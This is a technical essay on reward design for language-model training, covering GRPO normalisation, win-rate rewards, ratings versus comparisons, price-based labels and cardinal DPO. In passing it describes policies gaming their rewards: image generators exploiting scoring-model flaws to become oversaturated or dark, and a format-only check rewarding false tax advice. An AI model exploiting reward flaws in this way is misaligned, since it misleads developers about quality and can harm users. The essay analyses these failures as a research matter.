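*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that dividing by the standard deviation of a question's rewards helps by adapting the size of each training step. When those rewards vary little, the objective curves gently near the current policy, so the algorithm can safely take a larger step. The division adjusts the step in roughly this way. Ge, Liang and colleagues prove a better bound on convergence speed than for training without the division, provided that the standard deviation averages less than 0.4 over questions and training steps. In their experiments, scaling separately for each question beat both no scaling and a single global scale at 1.5 billion parameters, but the three were statistically indistinguishable at 7 billion.

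The main proof assumes that training on one prompt doesn't affect the others, so extra weight on a prompt changes only how fast the model improves on that prompt. The defence is therefore compatible with the criticism. Per-prompt scaling may be a good way to train a model that can eventually answer every prompt well, but if the model has to give up quality on some prompts to gain it on others, the weights determine which ones it answers less well.

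### Win rates as rewards

Several recent methods replace scores with comparisons inside the training loop. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for image generation. With training on scores, one scoring model's ratings kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and another's rose while the images became unnaturally dark. The paper attributes this to an "illusory advantage", in which similar images get nearly equal scores and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns negligible differences into large advantages.

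The method generates eight images for each prompt, and a preference model compares every pair. An image's reward is its win rate, the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. GRPO then normalises the win rates as usual.

| Training signal | Score on the paper's 100-point benchmark |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 |
| Scores | 63.6 |
| Win rates calculated from the same scores | 64.3 |
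| Win rates from a preference model | 69.5 |

The third row isolates the effect of discarding the sizes of the gaps, which added only 0.7 points but greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. The other 5.1 points came with the change of judge. The method also tolerated errors. Flipping 10% of the comparisons at random lowered the final score only to 67.9.

The paper attributes the stability partly to win rates being more spread out than scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation in both cases, which gives the advantages the same overall spread. A more likely reason is that win rates limit the effect of one extreme score, so an image that exploits a flaw in the scoring model gains nothing from beating the others by a wider margin. In a group of eight, a single outlying score can produce an advantage of 2.65, but the top win rate always produces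 1.53 if there are no ties or cycles.

The limit applies equally to real differences in quality. The table shows what happens to the rewards of four responses under three treatments.

| Rewards | Mean subtracted | Standard GRPO | GRPO on win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 2, 1, 0 | 74.25, −23.75, −24.75, −25.75 | 1.73, −0.55, −0.58, −0.60 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| 1, 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0.74, −0.24, −0.25, −0.26 | 1.73, −0.55, −0.58, −0.60 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
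| 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0 | 0.26, 0.25, 0.24, −0.74 | 0.60, 0.58, 0.55, −1.73 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

Standard GRPO can't distinguish the first row from the second, but it can distinguish one excellent response among three poor ones from one terrible response among three good ones. Win rates are the same in all three rows. In the last row, training on win rates would push down the third response, even though it is nearly as good as the best. Wang, Li and colleagues consider the size of a score uninformative when images are similar. That assumption is reasonable if the scores are mostly noise at that level, but poor when one response contains a dangerous error.

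Comparing every pair also takes more computation. With groups of eight, the judge handled 112 requests per training step instead of 32, and computing the rewards took 7 seconds instead of 3. With groups of 16, computing the rewards took 22 seconds instead of 5. *ArenaRL* (2026) reduces the number of comparisons with a knockout tournament. It tested five tournament formats and favoured seeded single elimination as a balance between accuracy and computation, then used it to train agents for travel planning, research and writing. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) applies tournaments to long-form writing, with win rates over all pairs as a baseline.

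### When the reward depends on the other responses

The argument that subtracting the mean is harmless assumed that a response doesn't affect the rewards of the others. Win rates violate this assumption because each one depends on the rest of the group, so subtracting the mean has a different effect. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that raising the group's average reward would require crediting each response with its effect on the others. GRPO instead penalises a response for raising the others' rewards, with a weight of 1/(K − 1) in a group of K.

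The win rates in a group always average one half, so no policy can raise the average. GRPO can still learn from them because it trains each response to beat the others, which is a form of self-play. Without the division by the standard deviation, an equilibrium of this game is a von Neumann winner, although training may circle around it when preferences are cyclic.

The same competition works against rewards for variety. Suppose a developer adds a bonus when two sampled answers differ. In a group of two, either both answers get the bonus or neither does, so subtracting the mean removes it completely. Two different good answers then get zero advantage, just as two copies of one good answer would. In groups of four, a third of the bonus's proper weight remains, and in groups of eight, three sevenths. Tripling a simple bonus like this one corrects the problem in groups of four, but no multiplier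 works in groups of two.

Gao and colleagues' remedy, Team-GRPO, gives each response an advantage of

K × (average reward of the group − average reward of the group without that response).

Team-GRPO was tested on survey questions, where the aim was to reproduce the spread of human opinion instead of the most popular answer. With two samples per question, GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer and raised the squared error from 0.20 before training to 0.49. Team-GRPO reduced it to 0.08.

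## Can people give usable utility judgements, and do agents trained on them do better?

Preserving the scale of a score helps only if people use the scale consistently. Someone who gives an answer 8 out of 10 today may give it 6 tomorrow, and a colleague may never give more than 7. Developers have mostly avoided this problem by asking for comparisons. But people can also say roughly how much an improvement matters to them, and in the few experiments so far, models trained on such judgements did somewhat better than models trained on comparisons alone.

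### The case for comparisons

To score a painting or an essay, judges have to decide what each score means and apply it consistently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators both rated and compared paintings. The paper notes that rating requires each annotator to internalise an absolute scale from 1 to 5, while comparing requires only a relative judgement. A judge who scores everything a point too high, or who grows harsher during the afternoon, still picks the same winner when comparing two items side by side.

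Yet anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is larger. Scores should therefore carry at least as much information as comparisons, provided that both kinds of judgement have "the same type of statistical fluctuation", an assumption that *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this assumption with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give a number for every item or to pick the larger of two. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors.

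| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when giving numbers | Median time comparing | Median time giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
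| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Relevance and taglines have no right answers, so errors in those tasks are disagreements between workers. Comparing items produced fewer errors in every task, but the advantage was smallest for taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot's writing. The times are for the whole task, and workers who compared items made half as many judgements if each item appeared in only one pair. In that case, their time per judgement was clearly shorter only for distances and spelling.

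A comparison also carries less information than a number, so fewer errors per judgement don't guarantee better estimates. Shah and colleagues prove that estimation error shrinks at the same rate for both methods as judgements accumulate, so which is better depends on how noisy each method is, not on the number of judgements. When they estimated the true values from five workers at a time, comparisons halved the squared error for distances (0.17 against 0.33) but gave no improvement for spelling mistakes (0.36 against 0.35). They also rescaled every set of estimates to the same range as the true values, which gave the comparison-based estimates a zero and a unit that comparisons alone can't determine. They recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

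Later studies differ on whether comparing is faster than rating. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a handful of raters took 14 seconds to compare abstract artworks and 25 seconds to rate them, though some raters were more accurate when comparing and others when rating. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in time, partly because raters spent so much of it reading the captions. Reading time matters even more with chatbot answers, because a judge has to read both answers to compare them.

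Comparisons are also far from perfectly reliable. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) cites agreement rates between 73% and 77% for summaries, 63% for helpful and harmless answers, and 60% for music. If two independent judges each choose the better response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 63% agreement means each is right about 76% of the time.

The format can also change what people value. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) had some annotators rate responses and others rank the same responses, and sometimes the higher-rated response was ranked lower. In one case, the annotators who ranked the responses favoured the denser one and found the other dull. The paper attributes this inconsistency to systematic differences in what annotators prefer under each format, which averaging over more annotators wouldn't remove.

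### Model judges and ties

Language models now do much of this judging. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, choosing the answer with the higher score, with ties broken at random, achieved 21% of the improvement a perfect judge would make over random choice. Asking GPT-5 directly which answer was better achieved 61%.

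The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over the whole dataset, which is the usual check, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. About three quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts. That part is the offset b(x), which doesn't affect which policy is best. A developer who checks only the overall correlation will overestimate how useful the scores are for training.

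Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found an advantage for scores over comparisons. Four open-weight models first judged pairs of answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. The researchers then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when they compared answers, but only 9% when they scored each answer from 1 to 7. In a second dataset, the judges assessed only whether answers followed formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair did. The judges gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

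Both studies show that model judges often give two answers the same score but rarely declare a tie when comparing them directly. A tie is correct when the answers are equally good, as in the formatting test, but it misses a real difference when one is better, as in many of Landesberg's pairs. The 9% figure also depends partly on how sensitive the scores are. A judge whose scores rarely change will rarely change them for a bad reason, and the MT-Bench test didn't measure how often the scores responded to a real improvement.

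How often a model judge makes the same choice may also be a poor measure of how far apart it scores two answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common one. Yet GPT-4o-mini, one of the two models, never changed its verdict on eight of the pairs. Across all 29 pairs, its average scores for the two answers differed by a mean of only 0.19 points out of 10. Even if the eight pairs accounted for the entire difference, their average gap would be 0.7 points. Most answers scored above 9, so the 10-point limit may have hidden some larger differences.

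### Why a five-point rating is only ordinal

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which annotators rate helpfulness on a five-point scale, numbered 0 to 4 for training, where 0 means not helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful. If one policy always earns a 3, and another earns a 4 half the time and a 1 the other half, the first looks better because its average rating is 3 and the second's is 2.5.

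But the labels only rank the levels from worst to best. If the true utilities of the five levels were 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the first policy would average 3 and the second 5.5. Any increasing set of numbers fits the labels, so an average of ratings depends on an assumption about the gaps between levels. Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary rating scales for this reason.

Ratings still add information to comparisons within a prompt, because they rank responses to different prompts in a single order. But they don't measure how much is at stake on each prompt. A wrong drug dose and a useless cover letter might both get a 0 for helpfulness. Adding more levels doesn't necessarily help, because the rater may not use them. GPT-5 used about 20 of the 101 scores available to it.

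### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people for the most they would pay to replace the worse of two responses with the better one. Prices can provide the common unit across prompts that their impossibility theorem requires. Judges still compare two responses, so they don't need an absolute standard, but they must say how large the difference is.

Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, produced more than 25,000 such judgements on responses from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. In one example with a high price, 6.34, the worse response to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In another with a low price, 0.13, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal and informative. The labellers said that naming a price took roughly 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone,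 an estimate the paper describes as anecdotal. On a small shared set of examples, the labellers agreed about 67% of the time, within the range for ordinary comparisons. The paper doesn't report how closely two people's prices for the same improvement matched.

The labellers' payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research in which real and hypothetical payments were not very different. Overstating every price by a third would be harmless, because it only changes the unit. Relative prices would be distorted if people overstated what they would pay for safe medical advice, perhaps because it sounds responsible, but not what they would pay for better wording. The labellers were also pricing answers to other people's questions, so a price may not reflect what the answer was worth to the person who asked.

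Wealth affects prices too, since a dollar matters less to a richer person. The researchers divided each labeller's prices by that labeller's standard deviation, which removes differences due to wealth but also any real differences in how much the labellers cared. They justify this with the theorem that multiplying a reward by a constant changes nothing. But the theorem allows only one constant for the whole reward function, so using a different one for each labeller requires an assumption about how to compare people.

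### Learning from prices

To fit a reward model to prices, Whitfill and Slocum replace the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error. If w is the price of moving from response y⁻ to response y⁺, the loss is

average of (r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − w)².

The average utility judgement minimises the squared error, so if labellers rate three similar improvements at 1, 1 and 7, the model learns a utility gap of 3. The data for a Bradley–Terry model would record only that each improvement was preferred.

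They also adapt DPO, using its implicit reward in place of r. Let h again be the shift in log-odds towards the better response, relative to the reference policy. The loss becomes

average of (λh − w)².

This is the IPO loss with a different target for each pair. IPO pulls every h towards 1/(2λ), while the new method, cardinal DPO, pulls it towards w/λ. With λ = 1 and two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, a price of w = 2 gives the better response a probability of 88%, and a price of w = 0.1 gives it 52%.

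The 56% lower error on held-out prices, compared with training on choices alone, suggests that prices carry information that choices lack. The Bradley–Terry model makes no prediction about how gaps vary from pair to pair, so the fact that prices don't follow a logistic distribution is not good evidence against it. Suppose every pair in a dataset had a true gap of 1, and judges chose the better response 73% of the time. The model would hold exactly, yet accurate prices would all equal 1. Adding pairs with dangerous errors would change the distribution of prices even if the judges stayed the same. A proper test would collect many choices and prices for each pair, then check whether pairs with higher average prices had the win rates that the logistic curve predicts.

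### Three experiments with prices

The first experiment used two policies that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which policy they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred policy in 90.3% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.3%. The two methods agreed in 353 cases. The percentages imply that in the other 48, only Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred policy 32 times, only ordinary DPO did so 4 times, and the labellers were indifferent 12 times. So ordinary DPO's comparisons were usually enough, but Cardinal DPO's prices were much better when the two methods disagreed. The result may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising.

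In the second experiment, a reward model served as the judge. Cardinal DPO learned from the exact difference between its scores for two responses, while ordinary DPO learned only which score was higher. Both methods fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model. Cardinal DPO improved the average reward by 50% more, and reached a higher average reward after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. At that rate, exact scores would be worth collecting even if each cost up to seven times as much as a comparison. But people can't give exact scores. The simulated judge also made no mistakes, so the comparisons lacked the noise that can reveal how far apart two responses are.

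The third experiment used the real prices to train the same language model.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks held-out pairs as the labellers did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
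| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, training on prices didn't increase the number of pairs the model got right, but more of those pairs differed in substance and fewer in style. Of the two sets of weights, Claude's importance ratings are more persuasive because they don't come from the prices used in training.

The effects are small, and both models ranked pairs barely better than chance. The results also varied widely with λ. At λ = 0.01, ordinary DPO ranked 50% of pairs correctly and cardinal DPO 65%. At λ = 0.25, both ranked only 34% correctly, which is hard to explain for models trained to match the labellers' choices. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, the difference is about ten more wins, and the paper gives no margin of error. The two methods scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The first and third experiments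 therefore support using prices to set priorities, but they don't show how much a large model would gain.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Whitfill and Slocum's labellers gave a price and a choice in one answer. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had annotators rate two responses separately and then compare them, so they could train one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons of the same text. Annotators could not declare a tie and had to say whether the better response was slightly better, better or much better, which gave each comparison a strength m of 1, 2 or 3.

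The two kinds of judgement mostly agreed, partly because the same people gave both in one sitting. The correlation between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90. When two responses had equal ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so comparisons captured differences that were missing from the five-point ratings.

To use the strengths, the researchers multiplied each comparison's loss by m:

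L(r) = − average of m · log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

This has the same effect as repeating the stronger comparisons. Suppose 80% of annotators think A is much better than B, and 20% think B is slightly better. The ordinary loss gives a reward gap of ln(80/20), or 1.39, while the weighted loss counts each stronger judgement three times and gives ln(240/20), or 2.48. The table shows how accurately each reward model ranked pairs on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks. The overall figure also includes a category of easier chats.

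| Training data for the reward model | Overall | Harder chats | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings, then comparisons by direction | 92.7 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

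Extrapolating the change in the network's weights between the last model's two stages raised its score to 94.1. Subtracting m from the gap inside the logistic function, another way of using the strengths, scored 91.5, no better than using direction alone.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. RewardBench can't fully test that conclusion because it checks only whether the better response gets the higher score, so a reward model could score 100 even if the gaps between its scores were badly distorted. Ratings had another advantage, because the model trained on them gave scores that kept their original meaning. These scores were typically between 0 and 4, so a developer could discard every response below 3. The best comparison-based model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which mean little except relative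 to other responses to the same prompt.

The data cleaning also removed most of the disagreement between annotators, which a Bradley–Terry model uses to estimate the size of a gap. For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar judgements, then removed pairs on which annotators still disagreed widely or had no clear preference on average. This raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, but it means the model has to rely more on the stated strengths.

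Recording preference strengths made almost no difference when policies were trained directly on the comparisons with DPO. One version without strengths and two with them scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, slightly below the original model's 55.7. Using the best reward model with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, made a much larger difference, raising the score to 85.0. GPT-4-Turbo judged the answers, and the REINFORCE model's were 27% longer than the original model's.

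### Graded comparisons

Developers often collect graded comparisons and then discard the grades. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, report that annotators for Llama 3 chose among four levels of preference, but training merged the top two levels and dropped the rest. They propose giving each label a number Z between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie, and minimising

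− average of [Z log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) + (1 − Z) log σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))].

The key assumption is that an annotator's answer, Z, equals on average the share of the population that prefers y₁. Suppose that share is 80%. If annotators can answer only 0 or 1, 80% answer 1 and the rest answer 0. If they can also answer 0.5 for a tie, 60% might answer 1 and 40% might answer 0.5. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06, so the developer needs fewer than half as many labels to estimate the share with the same precision.

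This method makes better use of limited data but doesn't identify anything new. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, graded and ungraded labels lead to the same loss for every reward model. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. A grade then measures how many people prefer a response, not how much better it is, so correcting a spelling error and correcting dangerous medical advice would both get the top grade.

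The paper's experiments used simulated labels. The researchers took the population shares from a large reward model and generated labels from them so that the assumption held. They then trained two small reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
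| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact population share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from allowing ties. Real annotators might do worse, since they would have to guess without bias what other people prefer. A second experiment varied the share of ties in a training set of fixed size. Shares between 0% and 75% made no consistent difference to accuracy on RewardBench. Accuracy fell below 50% when the set contained only ties, because a model can fit such data by giving every response the same score.

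*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds a different kind of grade, labelling each response good, normal or bad. These labels anchor the reward to an absolute scale, so the preferred response in a pair can still score badly. They raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points across four sizes of reward model. On a second average that includes RewardBench, which has known data contamination, accuracy fell slightly for three of the four sizes. Gains in ranking accuracy may understate the labels' value, since their main purpose is to show whether a response is good enough.

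### Strength from agreement between annotators

ResponseRank can use any signal that orders comparisons by strength of preference, including response times, stated strength and agreement. Suppose a group contains two comparisons with predicted gaps of 1.7 and 0.5, and the signal ranks the first preference as stronger. The method adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero and calculates the probability of the correct order. The first comparison comes top with probability e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1) = 0.67, and the second then beats the imaginary one with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62. Training increases the product of these probabilities, which favours positive gaps, where the preferred response scores higher, and wider gaps for stronger preferences.

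Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of responses. They trained reward models on 30 random splits of the data and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2.

- **Agreement between annotators** raised accuracy by 3.0 points over a Bradley–Terry model. It also matched that model's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs.
- **Stated strength**, either slight or clear, raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
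- **Response times** did poorly, although faster choices should indicate stronger preferences. The recorded times also included writing justifications and answering other questions.

The most successful signal was therefore how often annotators chose a response, which the Bradley–Terry model already relies on. The Bradley–Terry baseline used no information about strength, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the ranking method from the benefit of knowing how four people voted. Agreement also has the same weakness as graded comparisons, since annotators can be unanimous about something trivial. Part of the improvement on MultiPref came from the form of the loss, because even random strength rankings beat the main baseline there, though they didn't help on RewardBench 2.

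The researchers also trained agents on three simulated robotics tasks and a driving task, using the difference in true return as the strength signal. Agents generally did better with ResponseRank, but with only five runs each, many of the differences were within the margin of error. These tests come closer to showing whether agents benefit from knowing how much better one option is than another, although the simulated signal was far more accurate than a person's would be.

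### When the score leaves out what matters

A rubric or an automatic check avoids asking people for a single number, but someone still has to choose the criteria. HelpSteer2's annotators rated correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as well as helpfulness. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that a reward model trained on all five ratings scored 92.4 on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0 scored by a model trained on helpfulness alone. A developer who uses all five ratings also has to choose weights to combine them. Because each rating is ordinal, the weighted total can't be treated as a utility without a further assumption about the gaps between levels.

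A program can apply its criteria without error and still reward the wrong thing. One prompt from Tripathi and colleagues asks for a summary of how to pay taxes in exactly three paragraphs, with certain keywords and some bullet points. Their checks can verify the format, but they would pass a correctly formatted answer that gives false tax advice. If a developer used the number of instructions followed as a reward, that answer would earn the maximum, while a correct answer with a fourth paragraph would lose a point. This reward would give a policy no incentive to get the tax rules right.

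Precise numerical rewards have led to failures in training. The version of DeepSeek-R1 trained on rule-based rewards mixed languages, and an image generator trained on scores produced oversaturated images. Collecting more of the same rewards would not have revealed either problem.

People who compare whole responses can object to a flaw that nobody thought to list. But irrelevant qualities can also affect open-ended judgements, as the assertive tone did with the model judges. Asking for a price has the same strength and weakness. A labeller can put a high price on correcting a dangerous dose even if no rubric mentions doses, but only if they notice that the dose is wrong.
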